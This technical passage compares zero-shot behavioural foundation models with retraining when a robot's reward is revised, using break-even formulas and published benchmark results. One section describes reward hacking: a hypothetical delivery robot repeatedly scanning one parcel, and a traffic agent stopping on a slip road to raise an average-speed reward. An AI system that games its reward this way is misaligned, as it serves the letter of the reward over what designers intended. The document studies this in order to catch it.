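The break-even counts so far assume that a zero-shot policy is as good as one trained for the same reward, but it is usually worse. In the worked example, where pretraining takes as much compute as 20 training runs, the count is 19.2 if the policies are equally good. It rises to 32.9 if the designer deploys zero-shot policies and each one loses return worth 0.4 of a training run. It rises only to 20.2 if the designer uses zero-shot policies just to test rewards, then trains one policy in the ordinary way on the final reward. However, the designer may miss flaws in a reward when testing it with a weak policy.

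### How large the gap is

In early 2023, Touati and colleagues made the most direct measurement by testing eleven zero-shot methods on 13 tasks, using transitions from three exploration methods. They divided each method's score by the score of TD3 trained on the same stored transitions, relabelled with the task's reward. Forward-backward representations reached 81% on average, and 85% on transitions from RND, one of the exploration methods. The next best method reached 74%.

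These percentages depend on how good the comparison policy is. On one of the three datasets, TD3 did badly on every task for the four-legged robot, so a zero-shot policy could match it without being useful. The zero-shot and comparison policies also learned from the same stored data, so a designer who would collect new data for each retraining run may face a larger gap.

Newer results show how much the scores vary from task to task. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot returns for 20 tasks with simulated bodies. The table gives the returns on eight of them for forward-backward representations and three other feature-learning methods (ICVF, HILP and TD-JEPA). The maximum return is about 1,000, and all the task vectors come from ordinary regression.

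| Task | Forward-backward | ICVF | HILP | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walk | 921 | 850 | 943 | 754 |
| Two-legged walker, run | 353 | 307 | 332 | 316 |
| Cheetah, walk | 876 | 979 | 255 | 967 |
| Cheetah, run | 317 | 275 | 86 | 367 |
| Four-legged robot, walk | 482 | 501 | 561 | 535 |
| Four-legged robot, jump | 520 | 760 | 777 | 737 |
| Point in a maze, top left | 823 | 919 | 961 | 615 |
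| Point in a maze, bottom right | 131 | 402 | 2 | 192 |

A low return may mean that the task is hard, so these figures don't directly measure how far a policy falls short. But HILP's score of 255 for the walking cheetah must come mostly from the model, because two other models score above 960 on the same task. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models*. Their method, RLDP, scored 493 on making the walker flip, compared with 977 for forward-backward representations. On making the four-legged robot jump, RLDP scored 733 and forward-backward representations 567. A designer therefore can't assume that the model with the best average will also be best for the next correction.

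Tu and colleagues report the simulated humanoid's returns as a fraction of an expert's. They tested five copies of the FB-CPR model, which differed only in their random seeds, on 45 tasks. Computing the task vector for a task takes seconds. Ordinary regression gave an average return of 0.50, and two other methods raised it to 0.61 and 0.70 without changing the model. The humanoid therefore falls 30% to 50% short of the expert, depending on the method used.

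The gap can also disappear. On OGBench, a set of navigation and object-moving tasks, Tu and colleagues compared zero-shot policies with policies trained specifically to reach goals, using HILP features for both. The goal-trained policies succeeded in 37.7% of attempts. The zero-shot policies succeeded in 31.1% with ordinary regression and 39.1% with Tu and colleagues' own method.

### Why zero-shot policies fall short

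The features can't express some rewards, such as the parcel robot's penalty for passing people at full speed. The range of rewards that a model can express may also shrink during pretraining. Jajoo and colleagues trained features to predict the features of the next state, and found that the features of different states became more alike during training. If two states have nearly the same features, no task vector can give them very different rewards. Adding a small penalty for this similarity significantly improved the policies.

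Poor data coverage causes a different kind of error. If the data contain few examples of an action, the model may estimate its value poorly, and the policy then favors actions whose values the model has overestimated. Jeen found that a forward-backward model predicted higher returns as its dataset became smaller and less varied, while its actual returns were low. In one test, Jeen removed every leftward movement from a maze dataset. The ordinary model then reached neither of two goals, but a conservative version trained on the same data reached both.

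Training can also leave the policies and predictions only partly learned. A model's predicted number of future visits to a state should never be negative, but Zheng and colleagues, who developed BREEZE, found that ordinary forward-backward models often predicted negative numbers and enormous positive ones. A larger network of the same kind did not help, so they changed the architecture.

Sikchi and colleagues ran an experiment that helps separate these causes. They froze the policy networks of three pretrained models, so that only the task vector could change, and used TD3 to search for a better vector from a random starting point. The search optimized either the true reward or an approximation of it fitted to the features, using either stored or new transitions. They evaluated the results on the true reward.

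- With the fitted reward and stored transitions, the search already beat the zero-shot policy, by about 10 to 15% for two of the models. Information lost in fitting can't explain this improvement, because the search used the same fitted reward. Pretraining had not produced the best available policies even for the rewards that the features can express.
- With the true reward, results were consistently better, so fitting had also lost useful information.
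- With the fitted reward and new transitions, performance sometimes fell. Sikchi and colleagues suspect that the fitted reward is less accurate in states unlike those in the stored data, which would make this a problem of coverage.

The way the designer computes the task vector matters too. Ordinary regression makes the average squared error small, so an error in a common state counts for more than the same error in a rare one. Tu and colleagues point out that this can give the wrong rewards to exactly the states that the task is about, if they are rare. They prove that

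lost return ≤ (difference in visits) × (largest reward error),

assuming that the policy is optimal for the fitted reward. The difference in visits adds up, over all states, how much the policy's discounted visits differ from those of the best policy. A badly fitted reward therefore does no harm if it still sends the robot to the right places.

Their method, BLS, starts from the regression's answer and adjusts the task vector to widen the gap in fitted reward between the highest-reward states and the rest. It needs no new transitions and takes one to two seconds for the humanoid on a single GPU. BLS raised the average return on 18 of the 20 tasks with simulated bodies and the score on 42 of the 45 humanoid tasks.

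Adding features doesn't remove the need for a better calculation. Tu and colleagues trained HILP models with 25 to 1,000 features to steer a four-legged robot through a maze. With ordinary regression, success peaked at 74% with 50 features and fell to 9% with 500. With BLS, it stayed between 79% and 88%. The larger models still contained good policies that regression failed to find.

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* chooses task vectors whose policies stay close to the stored data. In Tu and colleagues' tests on OGBench with forward-backward representations, this method averaged 40.2% success, about the same as the 40.8% for regression. It did much better than regression on one task and considerably worse on others.

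### When an average hides the correction that matters

Researchers usually report a model's average return over a list of tasks. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, Ollivier (2025) writes this average as an expected return over a distribution of rewards and asks which model would maximise it. A task vector has a limited number of components, so many different rewards share the same vector. Ollivier proves that the best policy for a task vector is the optimal policy for the average of all the rewards that share it.

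Regression finds this average if the rewards are white noise, meaning that each state's reward is random and independent of every other state's. Fitting the reward to the features and acting optimally for the fitted reward then gives the highest expected return that those features allow. This is not true for every distribution of rewards, and Ollivier names rewards for reaching a single goal as an exception.

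A designer corrects the reward because the robot did something specific wrong, often in a rare situation, so the corrections are nothing like white noise. The closest of Ollivier's distributions is probably the one that gives positive or negative rewards to a few randomly chosen states. Ollivier proves that pretraining can maximise expected return directly for such rewards too, so a designer who expects corrections of this kind could include them in pretraining.

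An invented correction to the parcel robot shows how much an average can hide. The current reward is the robot's speed, minus 2 when it is within a metre of a person and minus 0.5 when it brakes hard. The designer now learns that the robot startles guide dogs, and subtracts another 10 whenever the person nearby has one. In the stored data, the person has a guide dog in 1% of these close encounters, regardless of the robot's speed or braking.

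None of the three features identifies guide dogs. The most relevant one is closeness, so regression spreads the penalty over everyone the robot comes close to. The weight on closeness changes from −2 to −2.1, because 1% of the 10-point penalty is 0.1. The robot should lose 12 points for passing a guide dog, but it loses 2.1.

Suppose one route passes a guide-dog training centre and another uses a slower street. The table gives each feature's discounted total and the resulting returns.

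| | Past the training centre | Slower street |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 8 |
| Closeness to people | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hard braking | 1 | 1 |
| Closeness to guide dogs | 0.4 | 0 |
| Return under the reward the designer wrote | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Return under the fitted reward | 7.45 | 6.45 |

The robot goes past the training centre and loses 3 of a possible 6.5 points, or 46%. If the model performed perfectly on 19 other rewards, its average shortfall over all 20 would be only 2.3%.

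Raising the penalty won't help, though the designer would probably conclude that it is too small and try. Both routes have the same total for closeness, so a larger penalty lowers both returns equally. With a penalty of 100 points, the weight on closeness is −3 and the robot still prefers the training centre, by 7 points to 6. Larger penalties only make it keep further away from everybody else. A designer who doesn't care about dogs and only wants people to have slightly more room would get the same task vector, so the model can't distinguish the two requests.

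The overall error of the fit wouldn't be much of a warning either. If the robot is close to someone in 5% of the stored states, the root-mean-square error over all the data is about 0.22 points, while the error for guide dogs is 9.9 points. A better check is to compare the written and fitted rewards in the states the correction targets. If they differ there, changing the penalty again won't help, and the designer needs a new feature or ordinary training.

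Better inference methods may not help with penalties. Weighted regression, an alternative that Tu and colleagues tested, multiplies each state's influence by e^(10r), where r is its reward. A state with a reward of 1 counts about 22,000 times as much as a state with a reward of 0, and a heavily penalised state has almost no influence. This suits tasks where the robot has to find a few good states, but the guide-dog correction concerns a few bad ones. BLS contrasts the top 5% of states with the rest on tasks like these, so the contrast itself doesn't distinguish a severe penalty from a mediocre reward.

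### Searching for a better task vector

If the model already contains a better policy, the designer can look for it by trying different task vectors in the environment. Sikchi and colleagues tried this with four pretrained models: forward-backward representations, HILP, PSM (which learns its features from the states that many different policies go on to visit) and FB-CPR. They used 64 tasks, 45 for the humanoid and 19 for four simpler bodies. Both of their methods start from the zero-shot task vector and leave the policy network unchanged.

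The pretrained model can predict the return from the fitted reward, but not from the part of the reward that the fit doesn't capture. Residual Latent Adaptation (ReLA) trains a small network to predict the return from that part and adds its prediction to the model's. ReLA then moves the task vector in the direction that increases the total. The agent keeps collecting transitions as the vector changes, and ReLA can learn from both old and new ones.

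Lookahead Latent Adaptation (LoLA) tests several task vectors near the current one. It returns the simulator to the same state for each vector and runs the corresponding policy for a fixed number of steps, between 50 and 250. Each vector's score is the true reward collected plus the pretrained model's estimate of the reward that would follow. LoLA compares each score with the average of the others and moves toward the vectors that did better. This requires resetting the environment to a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but rarely possible in the real world.

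Sikchi and colleagues found that 20 episodes of adaptation with LoLA improved returns over the zero-shot policy by about 10% on the simpler bodies and 40% on the humanoid. The humanoid's zero-shot policy therefore achieved at most about 71% of the return that the same model could produce (1/1.4 ≈ 0.71).

LoLA improved steadily in every set of tasks. ReLA also improved steadily on the humanoid, but on the simpler bodies its performance dropped at first, mainly in the point-mass maze. Updating all the weights of the policy network caused a much bigger initial drop. On the humanoid, it destroyed the pretrained behaviour within a few steps, and the policy did not recover quickly. Searching over task vectors is easier than updating the whole network, and it can only return policies that the model has already learned.

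Jeen also had little success with updating the network. Models pretrained on poor data and then trained further on good data did no better after 250,000 updates than models trained from scratch. When Jeen let pretrained models collect 250,000 new transitions, none of them consistently improved on its starting performance.

The resources needed for adaptation depend heavily on the method and on whether they are measured in environment steps or processing time. Twenty humanoid episodes are 6,000 environment steps, or 0.02% of the 30 million that Tirinzoni and colleagues used to train a separate policy. Sikchi and colleagues report that ReLA ran at about 14 frames per second and LoLA at about 2,200. If a frame is one environment step, 20 episodes with one of the simpler bodies take ReLA about 24 minutes and LoLA about 9 seconds. ReLA's time is about 0.1 of a four-hour training run from the previous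 experiments, although the hardware may differ. For 300 episodes, ReLA would need about six hours, longer than training a new policy.

More recent tests are less encouraging. Tu and colleagues gave ReLA and LoLA 20 episodes per task on OGBench and averaged the results over five kinds of features.

| Method | New episodes per task | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0 | 28.7% |
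| ReLA | 20 | 20.8% |
| LoLA | 20 | 27.7% |
| BLS | 0 | 35.1% |

Both search methods did worse than the zero-shot policies they started from, probably because OGBench gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so 20 episodes may contain very little to learn from. Sikchi and colleagues found large improvements mostly on tasks that give feedback throughout the episode. The parcel robot's reward also gives feedback throughout, but a correction about a rare event is more like OGBench's reward, because the robot has to encounter a guide dog before the search can learn about the penalty.

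### Three ways to account for the gap

The break-even formula uses training runs as its unit, so the designer has to decide how many training runs a 20% shortfall in return is worth. Suppose that a fully trained policy earns the delivery company £100 a day, a zero-shot policy earns £80, and a training run costs £500. Over 10 days in service, the zero-shot policy earns £200 less than the fully trained one, which is the cost of 0.4 training runs. Let ℓ be this loss per reward, measured in training runs.

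If the designer deploys a zero-shot policy for every reward, each reward costs c_z + ℓ instead of c_z. The break-even count becomes

N* = (C_pre + c_z + ℓ − C_first) / (c_f − c_z − ℓ).

With the usual illustrative values (C_pre = 20, C_first = c_f = 1 and c_z = 0.01), a loss ℓ of 0.4 raises the break-even count to 19.41 / 0.59, or 32.9 corrections. A loss of 0.9 raises it to 19.91 / 0.09, or 221. At 0.99 the denominator is zero. The lost return then cancels the saving from not training a new policy, and pretraining never breaks even. In the delivery example, ℓ reaches 0.99 when each policy stays in service for just under 25 days. Deploying zero-shot policies therefore makes sense only if the designer replaces them quickly or the lost return is worth little.

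A designer can also adapt each policy before deploying it. If adaptation takes 0.1 of a training run and leaves a loss of 0.1, the total for each reward is 0.21, and the count is 19.21 / 0.79, or 24.3. This assumes that adaptation works, but it often failed on OGBench.

The third possibility is to keep zero-shot policies out of service altogether. The designer fits a task vector for each version of the reward, watches the policy in simulation, and revises the reward until the behaviour looks right. Only then does the designer train a policy for that reward in the ordinary way. This adds one training run to the pretraining bill, however many revisions there were:

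N* = (C_pre + c_z + c_f − C_first) / (c_f − c_z) = 20.01 / 0.99 ≈ 20.2.

If the zero-shot tests miss one flaw, the designer discovers it after the full training run and has to revise the reward and train again. The count rises by about one, to 21.2.

| What the designer does with zero-shot policies | N* | Pretraining is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| Deploys them, with no loss | 19.2 | the 20th revision |
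| Deploys them, ℓ = 0.4 | 32.9 | the 33rd |
| Deploys them, ℓ = 0.9 | 221 | the 222nd |
| Deploys them, ℓ = 0.99 or more | none | never |
| Adapts them for 0.1, with a loss of 0.1 left | 24.3 | the 25th |
| Tests rewards with them, then fully trains the last policy | 20.2 | the 21st |
| Does the same but misses one flaw | 21.2 | the 22nd |

The best choice between a zero-shot policy and full training may change during a project. Early versions of a reward last for hours or days, so their zero-shot policies lose little. The last version may stay in use for years. Full training is worthwhile when a zero-shot policy's loss over its time in use would exceed the cost of a training run.

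These losses matter just as much when pretraining takes less time. The next table applies the same calculations to the measured training times, using the four-hour run as the unit and ignoring the time spent on task vectors. The losses are still illustrative.

| Pretraining time | No loss | Deploy, ℓ = 0.4 | Deploy, ℓ = 0.9 | Adapt | Fully train the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (forward-backward) | 0 | 0.7 | 9 | 0.25 | 1 |
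| 12 hours (conservative) | 2 | 4 | 29 | 2.75 | 3 |
| 20 hours (BREEZE) | 4 | 7.3 | 49 | 5.25 | 5 |
| 39 hours (BREEZE, heaviest) | 8.8 | 15.3 | 96.5 | 11.2 | 9.8 |

The loss would probably differ between these models, since BREEZE scored higher on average than the older ones. If an ordinary forward-backward model loses 0.9 per reward and BREEZE loses 0.4, their counts are 9 and 7.3, so BREEZE breaks even sooner despite taking five times as long to pretrain. A designer who intends to deploy zero-shot policies should consider a model's performance as well as its training time. A designer who only tests rewards and trains the last policy separately may do better with a quickly trained model, provided it is good enough to expose flaws in the rewards.

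### Flaws that a weak policy does not expose

Testing rewards with zero-shot policies keeps the count low only if those policies show the designer what a fully trained policy would do. A weaker policy may behave well simply because it isn't good enough to exploit the reward.

Suppose the parcel robot earns a bonus whenever its scanner registers a parcel at a door. A fully trained policy can earn 8 points by making deliveries, or 10 by scanning the same parcel repeatedly. The zero-shot policy makes more mistakes, so it would earn 6.4 points from deliveries and only 5 from repeated scanning, which takes precise movements. The zero-shot robot therefore delivers its parcels, and the designer approves the reward. After full training, the robot scans the same parcel repeatedly instead of making deliveries.

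Pan and colleagues found this pattern in 2022, when they varied agents' capability by changing the size of their networks, their training time, the precision of their actions and the noise in their observations. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one. Sometimes the behaviour changed abruptly. In one traffic simulation, the reward was the average speed of all the cars. An agent with a small network merged its car onto the motorway as intended, but one with a larger network stopped on the slip road, because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the motorway.

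Experiments by Sikchi and colleagues (2025) offer some indirect evidence. A fitted reward is an imperfect copy of the true one, so training on it resembles training on a flawed reward. When they used new transitions to search for a better policy under the fitted reward, the return on the true reward sometimes fell. This is consistent with stronger optimisation making a flawed reward more harmful. But the rewards in these experiments were correct as written, and the flaw came from fitting them. Neither study shows how often a designer's mistake goes unnoticed with a zero-shot policy but would become visible with full training.

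Fitting the reward can also hide mistakes. If the features can't represent the scanning bonus, regression removes most of it, and even a perfectly optimised zero-shot policy gains nothing by exploiting it. Ordinary training uses the reward as written, including the full bonus. To find such mistakes, the designer can list the states where the written reward is much higher than the fitted one and check whether a better agent could collect the difference repeatedly.

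Zero-shot tests can also raise false alarms. A policy may go too close to people because it is poorly trained or because regression diluted the penalty, and the designer then changes a reward that was already right. Each such revision takes very little compute, but a penalty raised to make a weak policy behave may be far too large for a fully trained one. Booth and colleagues also found that different algorithms rank the same rewards very differently, which is a reason for caution because this plan tests rewards with one algorithm and trains on the chosen reward with another.

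The share of flaws that zero-shot tests miss has a large effect on the count. Let m be the fraction of revisions that the designer makes only after a full training run has exposed the problem. The pretraining bill then includes 1 + mN full runs, and

N* = 20.01 / (0.99 − m).

| Share of flaws that only full training exposes | N* | Pretraining is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | the 21st revision |
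| 10% | 22.5 | the 23rd |
| 25% | 27.0 | the 28th |
| 50% | 40.8 | the 41st |
| 90% | 222 | the 223rd |

If almost every flaw needs a fully trained policy to expose it, the zero-shot tests save almost nothing. If most flaws are obvious, such as a robot brushing past pedestrians at full speed, the count barely changes. The designer will probably find the obvious flaws first, because subtle ones are hard to notice until the rest are corrected. As the reward improves, m is therefore likely to rise.

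A designer who doesn't know m can fully train a policy after every fifth revision, whether or not anything looks wrong. If these checks catch everything that the zero-shot tests miss, the count is 20.01 / 0.79, or 25.3. This adds about five training runs over 25 revisions, and a fully trained policy has a chance to exploit any hidden flaw within five revisions.

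## How much do cheaper ways of retraining raise the count?

By the time the first reward turns out to be wrong, the designer already has a policy that can steer and brake, a store of transitions, and perhaps a model of the environment. Most of the counts so far assume that the designer reuses none of these and instead starts from random weights and collects fresh data for every revised reward, which few designers would do. Reusing any of them can lower c_f, the resources needed to train a policy for one revised reward, and pretraining then needs more revisions to break even.

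### How fast the count rises

In the worked example, halving c_f roughly doubled the count. The next table assumes the first policy takes one training run and varies only c_f. The last three columns use the measured pretraining times, expressed in four-hour runs.

| c_f, in training runs | Worked example (20 runs) | Conservative forward-backward (12 hours) | BREEZE (20 hours) | BREEZE, heaviest (39 hours) |
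|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2 | 2 | 4 | 8.8 |
| 0.75 | 25.7 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 38.8 | 4 | 8 | 17.5 |
| 0.25 | 79.2 | 8 | 16 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 211 | 20 | 40 | 87.5 |

People in Booth and colleagues' grid experiment made 3.1 revisions on average. That would be enough to justify the conservative model if each revision took a full training run, but not if it took half of one. An automated search over 40 policies makes 39 revisions, which exceeds every count in the 0.5 row. In the 0.1 row, it exceeds only the conservative model's count.

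The ordinary forward-backward model's count stays at 0 however fast retraining becomes, because its pretraining took the same four hours as training a single policy, leaving no extra time to recover. If the designer has already trained the first policy, the count is instead 1/c_f, which rises from 1 to 10 as c_f falls from 1 to 0.1.

### Starting from the earlier policy

A warm start can skip the early part of training, in which the robot learns to move at all. The designer still has to collect new transitions and run every update after that.

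Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, added warm starts to an automated reward search. In their method, ROSKA, a language model writes six rewards in each of five rounds. From the second round, each policy starts as a blend of the best earlier policy and random weights:

θ = α·θ_old + (1 − α)·θ_random

The policy starts from scratch at α = 0 and inherits all of the previous policy's weights at α = 1. ROSKA mixes in random weights because a network that has finished training on one reward can be slow to learn another, sometimes slower than a fresh network. To choose α, ROSKA trains trial blends for 200 epochs each and uses the scores so far to pick the next α to try. The table gives average scores on three simulated tasks.

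| Task | Random weights | Half inherited | Fully inherited | Blend chosen by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, run | 10.25 | 11.00 | 11.06 | 12.07 |
| Humanoid, run | 7.24 | 8.13 | 6.24 | 9.10 |
| Robot hand, turn an object | 9.56 | 15.90 | 21.58 | 24.34 |

Copying the whole policy more than doubled the score for the hand but lowered it for the humanoid. The humanoid's standard deviation was also about six times as large as with random weights.

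Higher scores don't necessarily mean that retraining takes less compute. Huang and colleagues report that ROSKA used 89% as many training epochs as Eureka, which trains every policy from scratch, but their breakdown of the epochs shows that the warm starts did not produce this reduction.

| Epochs | Eureka | ROSKA | Smallest version of ROSKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 18,000 | 5,500 | 4,000 |
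| Four later rounds | 72,000 | 74,800 | 46,400 |
| Part of the later rounds spent choosing α | 0 | 57,600 | 43,200 |
| Total | 90,000 | 80,300 | 50,400 |

ROSKA used slightly more epochs than Eureka in the later rounds, which were the only rounds where it could inherit a policy. It saved epochs in the first round by dropping five of the six rewards after 500 epochs of training on each.

The smallest version used 64% of Eureka's epochs in the later rounds, and its average scores on the three tasks matched or beat Eureka's. With c_f at 0.64, the count in the worked example is about 30. But this version also trains only the best of every six policies to the end, which someone who corrects one reward at a time can't do. On the same schedule, a single correction would take nine trials of 200 epochs plus 800 more epochs. That is 2,600 epochs, or 87% of the 3,000 in a run from scratch, and the count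 would be about 22. The full version would take 5,200 epochs per correction. A fixed half-and-half blend may be more practical, since it needs no search and beat random weights on average in all three tasks. The evidence from other searches is weaker. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear benefit from warm starts, though its two best recipes kept them.

A warm-started policy may also get worse before it improves. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, found that many algorithms either lost performance early in fine-tuning or learned slowly, sometimes with effectively no improvement. An early loss only wastes training in a simulator, but a robot on a pavement could spend days hitting kerbs it used to avoid.

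Designers can prevent much of this by penalising the new policy for departing from the old one. In *XQCfD* (2026), agents trained without such a penalty completely unlearned their earlier behaviour in 6 of 11 environments and never converged. Agents in the other five didn't need it because their starting policies were weak, which left little to protect. In *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (2025), a similar penalty removed the early loss but could limit how good the policy eventually became. Making more updates per new transition also reduced the loss, but it uses more compute.

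The designer must also decide which networks to copy. Along with the policy, many algorithms train a value function, which predicts the return from each action. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same pretrained policy on six robot-arm tasks and compared a pretrained value function with a random one in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* Pretraining the value function helped little or not at all, and it hurt on several tasks. Any early advantage faded as training continued. The pretrained function predicts returns for the old policy, while fine-tuning requires predictions for a better one. This mismatch remained even when the old policy succeeded almost every time.

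The reward stayed the same throughout these tests. After a correction, the old value function is probably even less useful, because it also predicts the wrong reward. A warm start is therefore likely to save some of the work of learning to act, but little of the work of learning which actions are worth taking.

### Relabelling old transitions

The designer can also relabel the stored transitions with the revised reward and train a new policy offline, as Yarats and colleagues did with ExORL in 2022. Their agents had explored without a task, so their data was probably more varied than data from training on one faulty reward.

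Lange, Hafner and Riedmiller (2025), in *NFQ2.0*, tested relabelling on data from a real machine that had been learning a different task. The machine moved a cart along a track to swing a hinged pole upright and balance it. After 134 episodes, they relabelled the stored transitions with the opposite reward, which favoured letting the pole hang still, and trained a fresh network offline for 40 rounds of updates. The new policy brought a swinging pole to rest within a few oscillations, although it had never acted on the machine during training.

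Lange and colleagues also recommend continuing from the old network when the change is small, such as a narrower target for the pole's position. They found a fresh network more reliable when the goal is reversed. This fits the humanoid results for ROSKA, where full inheritance did worse than starting from scratch.

Offline training still requires some use of the robot, because it is hard to know when to stop training. In one repeat of the balancing task on stored data, Lange and colleagues got a good policy after 133 episodes' worth of data and a less reliable one after 134. They couldn't identify the best policy without running it. A designer may therefore have to test several saved policies after each revision, which takes environment steps that a single zero-shot policy would not need.

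The 2025 method *LaRes* pools and relabels the transitions of all its agents. It also rescales the rewards and constrains the policies' parameters to prevent policies from collapsing when their reward changes.

Sharing data this way reduces environment steps, but each candidate's policy still needs training. The four-hour runs behind the measured counts already used relabelled data, so the designer has no reason to expect relabelling to make the count in compute much higher.

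### Training a policy inside a world model

A designer can train a policy inside a world model instead of planning with it. The agent takes simulated steps, the computer scores them with the revised reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy. The designer can reuse the same world model for many revisions of the reward.

Pretraining a world model is also reward-agnostic, but the policy isn't trained until the reward arrives. As an illustration, suppose that the world model takes as much compute as 5 training runs and that training each policy inside it takes half a run. A behavioural foundation model that takes 20 runs to pretrain would use less total compute after (20.01 − 5.5) / 0.49, or 29.6, revisions. With a warm start at half a run and no world model, the count was 38.8.

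Imagined steps replace real ones, but the imagined steps and the policy updates still take compute. The method is most attractive when the real robot is slow or easily damaged.

Retraining inside a learned model fails when the policy relies on the model's mistakes. If the parcel robot's logs contain few close encounters, the model might predict that pedestrians always step aside. A policy trained inside it could then learn to drive straight at them. Small errors can also build up over a long simulated trip. The designer would have to run the new policy for a while, add the results to the data, and update the model, so a reward correction may still need some environment steps.

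### Preparing for a family of rewards

A middle course is to train on the reward the designer wants now and on many variations of it at the same time. Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, call their version RCRL. Published in March 2026, it works as follows:

1. The designer writes a nominal reward made of separate terms, such as speed and braking, each with a weight.
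2. The agent acts only on the nominal reward and stores the value of every term with each transition.
3. In each update, about half the transitions keep the nominal reward. For the rest, the algorithm multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4 and recalculates the reward.
4. The policy and value networks receive the chosen weights as an extra input, so they learn to behave differently for different weights.

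The designer can revise a weight later by changing this input, without changing the networks or running a regression onto features. The terms can be anything the computer can calculate from a transition, so the parcel robot's penalty for passing people at full speed could be its own term, as long as the designer lists it before training.

RCRL needs no extra environment steps. Updates take about 10% longer, and it stores one more number per reward term with each transition. The method helped larger networks more than smaller ones, so a designer with a very small network might have to enlarge it.

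Nauman and colleagues compared RCRL with other methods on ten tasks with simulated bodies, allowing 500,000 environment steps each. The table gives each method's score for the nominal reward, then its score for alternative rewards. The scores cover all of training, so they are higher for methods that learn quickly as well as for those that end with a good policy. PCC is a method for balancing several objectives. The forward-backward model started with the data from an RCRL run.

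| Simulated body | Ordinary training | RCRL | PCC | Forward-backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 790 / 240 | 828 / 633 | 807 / 797 | 642 / 392 |
| Dog | 420 / 162 | 441 / 324 | 238 / 230 | 95 / 80 |
| Humanoid | 99 / 48 | 154 / 130 | 138 / 136 | 6 / 5 |

RCRL did better than ordinary training on the alternative rewards, and slightly to substantially better on the nominal one. The designer therefore loses no performance on the current reward by preparing for the next. PCC did even better on the alternatives for two of the three bodies, but much worse for the dog.

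The forward-backward results are weaker evidence against the method than they appear, because such models usually train on far more data. FB-CPR, for example, used 30 million steps for its humanoid. But the comparison does show that when there is only enough data for one ordinary policy, training for a narrow family of rewards works better than training for all of them.

The family is limited because multiplying weights by positive random factors can't turn a bonus into a penalty or make a zero weight nonzero. The parcel robot's first reward ignored closeness to people, so RCRL trained on that reward could not have made the first correction. If the designer had included a small penalty of 0.5, the family would have barely reached the revised reward's penalty of 2.

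RCRL can also train on a list of quite different rewards, such as standing, walking and running. This widens the family of rewards, but the agent still collects data only under the nominal reward, so it may learn little about behaviour which that reward discourages. Nauman and colleagues switched agents from one task to another and continued training, using 54 pairs of humanoid tasks. Starting from an RCRL policy instead of an ordinary one improved learning in 74% of pairs, but the average gain was only 5%, so RCRL is at best a somewhat better warm start when the task changes.

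How much it raises the break-even count depends on q, the share of revisions that fall outside the family. Suppose that each of these takes a new RCRL run at 1.1 units of compute and that changing a weight takes none. In the worked example, the count is

N* = (20 + 0.01 − 1.1) / (1.1q − 0.01).

| Share of revisions outside the family | N* | Pretraining is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17.3 | the 18th revision |
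| 50% | 35.0 | the 36th |
| 25% | 71.4 | the 72nd |
| 10% | 189 | the 190th |

These figures assume the pretrained model can handle the revisions that RCRL can't. It may not be able to, since its features could not express the guide-dog penalty, for example. If most corrections only change weights, RCRL is probably the strongest competitor to reward-free pretraining, because it makes those corrections just as quickly and takes little more than one training run to prepare.

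### Which costs fall

Some of these methods save mostly data, and others save compute as well.

| Way of retraining | New environment steps per revision | Compute per revision |
|---|---|---|
| From random weights | A full run | A full run |
| Warm start | Fewer, if the old policy helps | Less, unless choosing the blend uses up the saving |
| Relabelling and offline training | None, apart from tests | About a full run |
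| Shared, relabelled store | Shared among all candidates | About one run per candidate |
| Policy trained in a world model | None, unless the model needs correcting | Imagined steps and policy updates |
| RCRL, changing weights only | None | Almost none |

Relabelling can remove most of pretraining's advantage when data is expensive. In the earlier example with a combined budget, pretraining on existing logs broke even after about 4 revisions. If the designer who retrains also relabels those logs, C_first and c_f both fall from 4 to 1, and the break-even point returns to 19.2 revisions.

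### When old data and old policies mislead

The case for pretraining is stronger if the old data lacks the states that earn high reward after the correction. Whether it does depends partly on the direction of the correction. A robot that passes too close to pedestrians records many close encounters, which provide the data needed to learn a penalty for them, but it may have few records of the slower streets it should use instead. A robot with too large a penalty keeps away from people, so it records almost nothing about passing them safely.

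Dong and colleagues found that one policy's actions were much less varied than those of three policies trained on the same data. When they started fine-tuning with data from several such policies, performance was 26% better on average than with a pretrained value function. So data from a single policy can be too narrow, but a designer might fix this by running a few more policies, without pretraining for every possible reward.

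The cart-and-pole results are mixed. With a reward that gave no guidance toward the upright position, one of five training runs never reached it in 300 episodes and learned nothing useful. When Lange and colleagues added one recorded success to the data, learning was fast in both runs they tried. Their reversed task needed no new data, probably because a machine learning to swing a pole up spends much of its time with the pole hanging low.

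Pretraining avoids these gaps only if it includes its own exploration. A behavioural foundation model trained on the same delivery logs lacks data on the same streets. Exploring those streets would fill the gaps, but that exploration would then count towards C_pre.

The other danger is that a warm-started policy keeps the behaviour that the designer wanted to remove. A penalty for departing from the old policy preserves its faults as well as its skills. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a less obvious form of this, in which some algorithms penalise actions that are rare in data collected by the old policy and its successors. Learning then stays near the states the old policy visited, even if nobody kept a copy of that policy.

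However, old behaviour doesn't always persist, as some agents in *XQCfD* lost theirs without a penalty. Jackson and colleagues also changed how training scored two unwanted habits of their coding model without starting again. The results for robots are less direct, because the fine-tuning experiments kept the same reward and ROSKA's tests measured overall scores, not whether a particular fault survived.

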